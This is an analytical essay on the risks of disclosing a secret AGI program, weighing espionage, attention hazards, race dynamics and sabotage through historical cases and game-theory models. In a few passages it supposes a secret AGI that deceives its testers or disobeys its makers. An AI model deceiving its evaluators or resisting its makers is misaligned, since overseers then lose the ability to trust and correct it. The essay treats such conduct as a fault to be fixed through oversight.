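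Releasing everything about the Manhattan Project could still have done harm. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes explains that the Soviets learned what worked and what didn't, so they avoided the Americans' dead ends. He thinks they would have built a bomb eventually, but espionage made it much faster and cheaper. Their first successful test came in 1949. By 1944, news that the project existed would have given Moscow almost no help, while technical details were still very valuable. A legislator who hears that a rival already knows about an AGI program should ask whether it knows only that the program exists or also how the technology works.

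Which facts are dangerous to reveal also depends on the rival. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* explains that the secrecy was meant to keep the Axis powers ignorant of the project, partly so that Germany would not speed up its own work. Soviet spies got inside the project, but German and Japanese spies did not. Gosling's Energy Department history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010), finds that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Germany would probably have learned much more than the Soviet Union from a speech about the project in Congress in 1943.

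*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI laboratory in the United States, and that at any given time the party might understand OpenAI's latest advances better than the American government does. The report draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including staff at leading AI companies and former intelligence officers.

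If they are right, revealing many facts about commercial AI would help China little. However, much of their evidence comes from anonymous sources whose accounts outsiders cannot check, and they were arguing for far tighter security. They were also describing private companies, and a classified program might guard its secrets better, although it would probably hire staff and buy equipment from the same industry. A legislator should probably put the chance that China lacks a given fact well below what officials claim, but above zero.

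### Al-Qaeda and the warnings about germ weapons

Direct evidence shows that public warnings can create an attention hazard. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison bought a pair of computers in Kabul. According to the man who sold them, they were loot from an office used by Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. One file was a message about biological and chemical weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, had sent to Atif on 15 April 1999.

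Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda "only became aware of" these weapons "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply, from easily available materials. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

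George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Both explanations could be partly right. Al-Zawahiri was describing his own group's reasons in a private message, so his account deserves a lot of weight, but it doesn't prove that al-Qaeda would have overlooked germ weapons if American officials had kept quiet.

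The attention also led to very little. The program started in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist could not get a disease-causing strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor continued the work in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. In terms of the formula, the warnings may have changed what the group did, but the group lacked the skill and materials to do much damage.

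AGI differs in both respects. A rival state already knows that AGI is worth building, so mentioning it in general terms creates hardly any attention hazard. But if a legislator pointed out a neglected training method or a cheap way to misuse the system, a capable rival could act on it much more effectively than al-Qaeda did with anthrax. Al-Zawahiri took notice because of the claim that the weapons were easy to make, so it seems safer to tell the public how much harm a system could do than how little it would cost to copy.

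### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of scientists tried to publish a frightening result along with the method that produced it. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person.

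The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert panel with no power to stop publication, to review the papers. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). In the same statement, NIH announced the main finding, that H5N1 had more potential to spread among mammals than scientists had believed, without revealing the methods.

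The board reversed itself in March 2012 after reading revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data and methods after further clarification. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority no longer thought the papers would enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them might damage international cooperation.

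The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that surveillance systems could soon make much use of the mutations. One of them, Michael Osterholm, accused government officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get a reversal, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

The journal editors would consider leaving out details only if scientists who needed them could get them some other way. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) records that officials had not found a secure way to share them by the March meeting. Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, gave this as part of the reason for the reversal, saying that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that no agency was willing to take on the job.

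The board had separated the finding from the method, but the government had no way to get the method to the people who could use it for defence. A legislator warning about AGI would have an easier task in this respect, because a few dozen experts with clearances could begin to check a secret program's safety, whereas flu surveillance depends on laboratories all over the world.

Judging what is safe to release would be harder for the legislator, who is working from memory. The board's eighteen voting members had the manuscripts and a classified briefing on the security concerns, and they still could not agree on whether Fouchier's paper was dangerous. The legislator should have a cleared expert read any planned statement before making it. The board also noted that both teams had used well-known techniques, which limits how much protection withholding the details provides. If a secret program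 had reached AGI by using familiar methods with more computing power, even a short announcement might give a capable rival most of what it needed.

In November 2012 the board listed four attributes that could justify restricting the publication of H5N1 research: the research produces a virus that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would take little extra information or hard-to-get expertise. These attributes apply quite well to an AGI program. A training method that any large laboratory could use tomorrow would meet all four if it led to a dangerous system that nobody could defend against. News of a failed honesty test would not meet the fourth, because nobody can build an AGI from it.

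*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) shows that American policy later put more effort into reviewing dangerous experiments before the government funds them. By the time a paper is ready for publication, the dangerous knowledge already exists. A legislator with a security clearance could likewise ask to review the riskiest AGI experiments before they begin.

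### Does disclosure help attackers or defenders?

People who favour openness often reply that disclosing a danger helps defenders prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe trace much of this argument to computer security. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term. OpenAI's critics also used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers could build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University soon reproduced and released a version of the model.

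Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of machines. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers limited protection. Nuclear engineering is at the other extreme, since the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves against a nuclear weapon.

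Shevlane and Dafoe think AI favours defenders less than software does, because AI can exploit ordinary human habits. They give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no update can change that. Software that detects fakes may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening every call would be expensive and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

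The danger of revealing what an AGI system can do may depend on whether defenders can repair whatever it attacks. If the system has found flaws in widely used software, telling the developers privately before telling the public could do a lot of good. If it has found a reliable way to manipulate people, describing the technique might help imitators more than their targets.

The argument has less force when the danger is misalignment. Shevlane and Dafoe deal mainly with deliberate misuse, and they note in an appendix that when a technology causes harm by accident, a key remedy is to fix the technology. If a secret AGI deceives its testers, other developers can look for the same fault in their own systems, and Congress can demand that the program pause until its staff fix it. An attacker gains little from knowing that the fault exists. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave the wider benefits of openness,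 including civilian control over science, out of their calculation, but they accept that these benefits could justify a disclosure even when it makes misuse somewhat more likely.

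## Would disclosure make rival states race harder?

Even if a warning reveals nothing about how to build AGI, it could change how much money and computing power a rival state commits, and how many safety tests that state skips to save time. Skipped tests matter even to people who don't care which country wins, because a misaligned AGI could harm everyone.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

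A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, and each knows only its own capability, then under the paper's formula each team sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, so if it wins, the chance of disaster is 25%.

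Now suppose the teams know each other's capability, and the second team's is 1.3. If the leader keeps its safety at 0.75, it scores 0.75, and the second team can beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.55. That gamble is worth taking because the second team gets nothing from losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety until the second team could win only by abandoning all precautions. This happens when the leader's safety equals its lead of 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%.

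The result depends on how close the teams are. For a leader with a capability of 1.5:

| Second team's capability | Chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 25% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 0% |

Knowing a rival's position makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. Across all possible pairs of teams, the formulas give an average chance of disaster of 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when everything is public. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, the risk is zero with these settings, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

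When there is less hostility, making capabilities public can lower the risk instead of raising it. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public.

The model doesn't quite fit a legislator's warning. It assumes that teams already know they are in a race, and that when information becomes public, every team learns about every other. A speech in Congress would show China where the United States stands without showing Americans where China stands. The model also leaves out the possibility that the news prompts a government to start a program it would not otherwise have had.

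### When shared information lowers the risk

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, so even a tiny lead is enormously valuable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the earlier model, where the leader always wins.

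In one set of calculations, with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information was more dangerous than private information when m was above about 6, and safer at lower values, where luck matters more. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, so a leader who sees a rival close behind has less reason to panic. Openness still shows weak states that they are far behind, which discourages them from taking risks to catch up.

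Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps in early research, when nobody is sure what will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. But a legislator is most likely to want to warn the public near the end, when officials say that AGI is months away. The researchers also found that states take fewer precautions if the loser of the race can cause a disaster through its own tests too. This condition seems likely to hold for AGI, since the second laboratory to build a misaligned system could also lose control of it.

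States act on their beliefs about how decisive an advantage AGI would give, and those beliefs may be wrong. The 2023 paper warned that hype about imminent human-level AI could add to the danger, and cited experts who thought such systems were decades away. That timeline now looks far too long, but the warning about hype still holds. A legislator who tells voters that whoever builds AGI first will rule the world gives rival states a reason to cut corners.

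The effect of hostility is more complicated than the two-team example suggests. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a laggard deciding whether to use a risky technology. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off unless it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the same research, a wider gap increases the risk between bitter enemies. A hostile state that is far behind may have little to lose by taking the risk, so a large American lead would not guarantee that disclosure is safe.

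The historical evidence for these models is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as their example of a close race becoming public. Eisenhower knew about the Soviet satellite program but underestimated it, and he had not made speed a priority for the American one. He did so after Sputnik, and the United States launched a satellite four months later. Their example of successful secrecy is South Africa, which assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. But South Africa's neighbours could hardly have built a bomb even if they had known about the program, so the case is little help in predicting what China would do.

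### Senator Johnson and the hydrogen bomb

One senator revealed a secret weapons effort in the middle of a race, apparently by accident. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials pushed for a hydrogen bomb, or "superbomb". A government advisory committee chaired by Oppenheimer condemned the idea in October on technical, political and moral grounds. The public knew nothing about the debate.

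On 1 November, Edwin Johnson, a Colorado Democrat on the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy, appeared on a television programme about whether there was too much atomic secrecy. Johnson, who thought there should be more, complained that scientists were anxious to give away a "top secret", then said that the secret was a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Wellerstein (2021), a historian of nuclear secrecy, quotes the transcript in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*. He thinks Johnson was rambling to win an argument rather than leaking on purpose.

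Few people noticed the story until the Washington Post put it on its front page on 18 November. Time reported that Washington's amateur physicists had noticed the round figure of a thousand, and that rumours of a hydrogen bomb were spreading through the capital.

Truman was furious. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and opposed a crash program, Truman told him they could have reconsidered the matter quietly if Johnson had kept his mouth shut. But people in Congress and elsewhere were now so excited, Truman said, that he had no real alternative to going ahead. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and secretly ordered officials to release nothing more about it without his approval.

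Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced Truman to act. Klaus Fuchs's confession in January that he had spied for the Soviets added to the pressure. According to Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*, Truman's advisers discussed whether Fuchs's information had given Moscow a head start. But the leak did not produce restraint. Although Oppenheimer's committee had made a strong case against the bomb, most of the public wanted it once they heard about it.

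The Soviets were already working on a hydrogen bomb before Johnson's disclosure. Their physicists had considered hydrogen weapons since the mid-1940s, and in 1948 Igor Tamm's group, which included Andrei Sakharov, began the work that led to the device tested in August 1953. The historian David Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviets saw the hydrogen bomb as a logical next step. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his circle already understood the weapon's potential and would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

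Truman's announcement may have had more effect. Less than four weeks later, on 26 February 1950, the Soviet government ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb, according to German Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist who wrote about the program's history. The order might have come anyway, since the Soviets had recently tested an atomic bomb and had scientists available for the next project. At most, the news seems to have raised the priority of work already under way.

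### How quickly AI companies follow one another

Commercial AI provides more recent evidence, although it mixes three effects. A rival may learn that something is possible, read how somebody did it, or copy the finished system's answers. A legislator's speech would mostly have the first effect.

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first public reasoning model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI revealed that it had used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, and that o1 did better when it had more time to reason. It did not publish the full training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model. On 20 January 2025, about four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as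 well as o1 in mathematics and programming.

DeepSeek was probably already moving in the same direction when OpenAI announced o1. It had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. OpenAI's model then showed that the approach justified more computing power.

DeepSeek also published its method, and others followed much faster. Within days, researchers at Berkeley used it to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle for about $30. Training on another model's outputs was also cheap. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning produced by a Google model. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics.

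This kind of copying, known as distillation, requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights or training method. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. Fortune also reported in June that Chinese models still lagged behind American ones, and that DeepSeek's newest model, V4, performed about as well as American models released in February and March.

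Gaps between commercial products probably understate how long a rival would need to match a secret program. Nobody outside the program could query its system, so a rival could not distill it without a theft. The program might also be well ahead of anything on sale. But a rival government could give its scientists far more computing power than DeepSeek has.

### What happened after the Mythos announcement

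On 7 April 2026 Anthropic did something fairly close to partial disclosure when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and described the model's unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, but declined to release it to the public. It gave a limited version to a group of organisations that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, but no Chinese companies, so that they could repair their systems first.

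Many Chinese commentators took the claims seriously. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates an article in which the technology outlet Founder Park argued that if the best models are no longer on sale, trailing laboratories will be unable to distill them and will struggle even to learn how they work. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that Chinese security companies would have to find and patch the same flaws on their own.

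By June the discussion had turned to catching up. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026), an official at a Chinese state think tank on international relations, wrote that Mythos made it more urgent for China to develop technology it controls. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap as Anthropic said Mythos was getting closer to improving itself. In June a cofounder of the Chinese company Z.ai told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

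Chinese officials also thought about defence. On 16 June nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology firms attended a seminar on the danger Mythos posed to the financial system (Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance* (2026)). In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for better monitoring of AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials privately feared the United States could turn the model into an offensive cyber weapon.

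A rival might also respond by hiding its own work. ChinaTalk mentions a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Four of its writers gave estimates from 10% to 45% for the chance that Beijing would keep a Mythos-level model inside laboratories and ministries. The writer who gave the highest figure pointed to China's record of secret strategic projects and thought a model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory.

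None of this shows that the announcement led the Chinese government to spend more or any laboratory to skip a safety test. Companies also have a commercial reason to promise they will soon catch up.

The best evidence of speed is Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. On 17 July, 101 days after the Mythos announcement, its developer, Moonshot, said it performed nearly as well as Fable, the model of the same class that Anthropic offers to general customers (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world's largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). But Moonshot had probably started work on K3 before it heard about Mythos, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a model that large usually takes months to prepare and train.

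### Are rivals already racing as hard as they can?

Daniel Kokotajlo used to object to openness because he thought somebody who neglected safety or used AGI to seize power would win the resulting race. In his AI Futures Project essay, he drops that objection because he expects rivals to go about as fast as they can whatever anyone announces, and the Chinese government to find out by spying. He also suspects that project leaders and the White House exaggerate the downsides of openness, because the arguments in a safety case do little to help a competitor go faster.

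The physicist Edward Teller, who later campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, had a similar view in 1945. *In any light*, by Galison and Bernstein, quotes his letter to Enrico Fermi, in which he said that if such a bomb was possible, the two of them could delay it by some years but not prevent it. He thought international control might be more stable if people understood the full extent of the danger.

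Kokotajlo's first reason is stronger for companies than for governments. A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote in September that other companies' models would advance even if he slacked off, so he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race" (Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). It seems that a warning from an American senator could not make him work any harder. But the Chinese government could do much more than it does now. It could pool the chips of competing companies, draft their best researchers into one laboratory and waive its own safety rules. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, public news of an American program might persuade them to do these things.

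Some of this danger remains even if a rival's spies have already found the program, because leaders can ignore a secret report more easily than a headline. Truman knew about the superbomb before Senator Johnson mentioned it on television, but afterwards he felt he had no choice but to pursue it. Chinese leaders don't face an opposition party, but their generals and ministries compete for money, and a public American program would help them argue for more.

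Publicity would also inform companies that have no spies. Competing American laboratories would learn that a goal is within reach, and investors might fund another attempt. The Johnson case suggests a further risk that the legislator's own government might speed up. An official commission has already asked Congress for a Manhattan Project-style program, so some members would probably respond to the warning by trying to give the secret program more money.

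A public warning is most likely to speed up a rival that didn't know about the program, has resources it hasn't yet committed, and thinks it is close behind in a race where finishing first is decisive. If the rival's spies already know the details and its laboratories are using every chip they can get, a warning should make little difference.

Staying silent to avoid a race can also do harm. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, recalls that many people in AI once thought it too dangerous to discuss AGI with Washington because doing so might speed things up. He says this silence left many officials unaware that AGI could arrive soon, or inclined to dismiss the possibility.

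### Sabotage and attack

A rival that cannot win the race might try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligent AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might start by spying and covertly interfering with a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centers and their power supplies, and finally bomb the data centers.

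Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, because no government would bid for dominance if it expected others to wreck the attempt. But a rival can only deter a program it knows about. If the program is secret, its leaders may believe they can finish before anyone reacts, so an early disclosure could restore some deterrence. A late disclosure is more dangerous, because a government that suddenly learns its enemy is weeks from AGI has little time to negotiate and a strong reason to strike.

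The nuclear comparison has a weakness. Each side could count the other's missiles and know roughly what a nuclear attack would do, whereas nobody can be sure how far sabotage would set back an AGI program. Copies of the weights may exist elsewhere, and the program's staff could move to another data center. An attacker might therefore start a war and gain only a few months. The threat of sabotage may also make a program more secretive and hurried, leaving less time for testing.

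Beall worried that governments would be more tempted to start a preemptive war as they realised that AGI could give one country a permanent advantage. He listed attacks on training runs, strikes on data centers and the assassination of scientists among the dangers. In August 2026 the OECD's *AI Escapes Control in US, Sparks Security Fears* described American officials warning of extreme measures, possibly including military action, to prevent China from reaching AGI first. This is weak evidence, since the OECD's monitor used AI to summarise press reports and the summary names no official. Still, if American officials might consider attacking a rival's AGI program, Chinese officials might too.

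A rival state has more reason to sabotage the program if it expects to lose the race permanently, knows what to target and thinks it can escape retaliation. A legislator can't do much about what the rival expects, but can withhold details that voters don't need when deciding whether the program should exist, such as where its computers are, how they are powered and who its key scientists are.

### When openness reassures a rival

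Governments often overestimate their enemies, so accurate information can reduce the pressure to race. Albert Einstein, who had urged Franklin Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

The American fear of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s is a clearer case. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds within a couple of years. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Americans learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviets might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing what they had.

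That is possible, but most of the American buildup came after 1961. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles, although its leaders had known for years that the original fear was false. By then the program had money, factories and political supporters. Accurate information can prevent a buildup only if the other side gets it before it has built its response.

A warning about a dangerous program may also be a poor way to reassure anyone. If a legislator says the system could break into foreign banks, people in China will be at least as alarmed as Americans. News that the system disobeys its makers is more likely to calm a rival, because a government that can't control its AGI can't reliably use it as a weapon. But the rival might also see a chance to overtake the United States while American engineers fix the fault. Reassurance works best when the rival believes something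 worse than the truth and can check the correction.

Governments can also offer a trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers help with civilian nuclear power to countries that give up weapons. In an AGI agreement, the United States might share medical or scientific systems if China stopped training more powerful general ones. China would probably also demand limits on the American program and inspectors to check them.

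## How much can outsiders work out from a partial disclosure?

A legislator who leaves every dangerous fact out of a warning can still reveal some of them, because readers will draw inferences from what remains. They may notice which precautions the government recommends, which sentence is missing from a later version, or who has stopped talking. The US government in effect tested this publicly in December 2026, when it warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption but would not say which kind of encryption was affected.

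### The encryption warning of 2 December 2026

The warning came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Officials said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*). In a separate notice the same day, the agency urged the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand a future quantum computer.

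Two older families of algorithms protect most of the internet. In RSA, a user publishes a very large number that is the product of two secret primes, and an attacker has to find the primes. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the user's computer adds a known point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, and an attacker who sees only the end point has to find that number. Among the standard curves, the 256-bit P-256 and Curve25519 are very common, while P-384 and P-521 are larger and harder to attack.

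The NSA published its notice with advice about which algorithms to look for and replace. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, went through the advice that day. The table follows his reasoning in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026).

| What the NSA wrote | What Valsorda inferred |
|---|---|
| AI companies made the discoveries (and the NSA reported no progress in building quantum computers) | The attack probably runs on ordinary computers |
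| Operators should move to the post-quantum standards | Those standards are still sound |
| Operators should look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and for EdDSA, a signature scheme that usually runs on Curve25519 | Both popular kinds of 256-bit curve are under suspicion |
| They should also look for "pairing-based" cryptography | Another hint, because this mostly uses curves of about 256 bits |
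| RSA with 3,072-bit keys and P-384 are acceptable stopgaps | RSA and the larger curves might be fine for now |
| Operators may use a mixture of old and new encryption that the NSA had previously advised against | The NSA is in a great hurry |

The NSA published a remedy without disclosing the weakness it addressed. A specialist needed only hours to conclude from the remedy that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

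In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026), a security developer who stresses that he is not a cryptographer, pointed out another oddity. The NSA still tolerated 2,048-bit RSA in some older equipment but made no such allowance for P-256, which the federal standards agency, NIST, had rated about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA. Perhaps the NSA saw no need for an exception because it knew of no equipment that could handle P-256 but not P-384, or perhaps P-256 had become weaker than 2,048-bit RSA.

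The second possibility would mean a big discovery. NIST measures strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. It rates P-256 at 128 bits and 2,048-bit RSA at 112, so breaking P-256 should take about 65,000 (2^16) times as much work. If P-256 is now the weaker of the two, somebody has cut the work of breaking it by a factor of more than 65,000.

### Would the NSA have published the same list anyway?

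Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, trusts Valsorda's judgment but infers less from the list. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would have expected those choices whether or not anyone had found a new attack. He thought the urgency had a more ordinary explanation, that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly it replaces its own systems. The cryptographer Adam Back dismissed the speculation as "Chinese whispers", pointing out that the NSA's approved list had excluded P-256 since 2015.

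Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a reader initially thinks the discoveries are equally likely to affect 256-bit curves or something else. If they affect the curves, the NSA would have a 90% chance of publishing this list. If they don't, and the NSA was writing its advice from scratch, the chance might be only 5%. The list should then raise the reader's confidence that the curves are affected from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or 95%. But if the NSA was mostly repeating old guidance, it might have had a 60% chance of publishing the list anyway. Confidence should then rise only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. In general, a clue is useful only if it would probably have looked different had the secret been different.

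Hurst's objection explains why the NSA approved P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, but not why it was lenient about 2,048-bit RSA, which the old guidance also excluded. Valsorda's reading therefore still seems more likely than not, though much less certain than it did on the first evening.

The next clue came on 3 December, when Google's browser security team announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, if they used P-256 keys. Hurst (2026) found in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four of the web's unexpired certificates depended on such authorities. The Chrome team mentioned "increased urgency" but did not explain why it singled out P-256.

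Garrett used Chrome's choices to estimate upper and lower limits on P-256's remaining strength. Chrome would keep trusting authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys, which suggested that P-256 was now weaker than those. It would also still accept P-256 in a website's own certificate, although it rejects 1,024-bit RSA, so perhaps P-256 was still stronger than that. On NIST's scale these limits are about 112 and 80 bits. An attack at the upper limit would take about four billion times as much work as one at the lower, so even a clever reader could tell very little about how bad the problem was.

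Google's action also has a simpler explanation. In *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, Martin (2026) observes that Google recommended replacement certificates that meet an older NSA standard, which has never permitted P-256. If Google was just following the NSA, its announcement repeats the first clue and adds hardly any evidence.

### Confusion, and a fall in bitcoin

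Other readers went much further than Valsorda. In the LessWrong post *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP* (2026), orthonormal took the notice as fairly strong evidence that AI had shown factoring, elliptic curves or both to be easy in theory. That fits badly with the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA, which depends on factoring being hard. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the Columbia computer scientist Steven Bellovin took that acceptance as a sign that AI systems had made no progress on factoring. Many people also confused the warning with research on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published two days earlier, which an outside panel had already found to be no threat to encryption in use.

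People who had inside information, or seemed to, made things worse. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something." Prince told readers to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. He later backed off and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said that people were reading too much into the advisories.

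Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reported that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He added that he didn't know the details. He also said that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the weakness to read a message, a qualification that headlines about a "break" tend to omit.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST had named no algorithms and that, as he understood it, the experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy. He worried that panic would push organisations into a rushed upgrade, which would cost far more than a planned one and could disable important systems.

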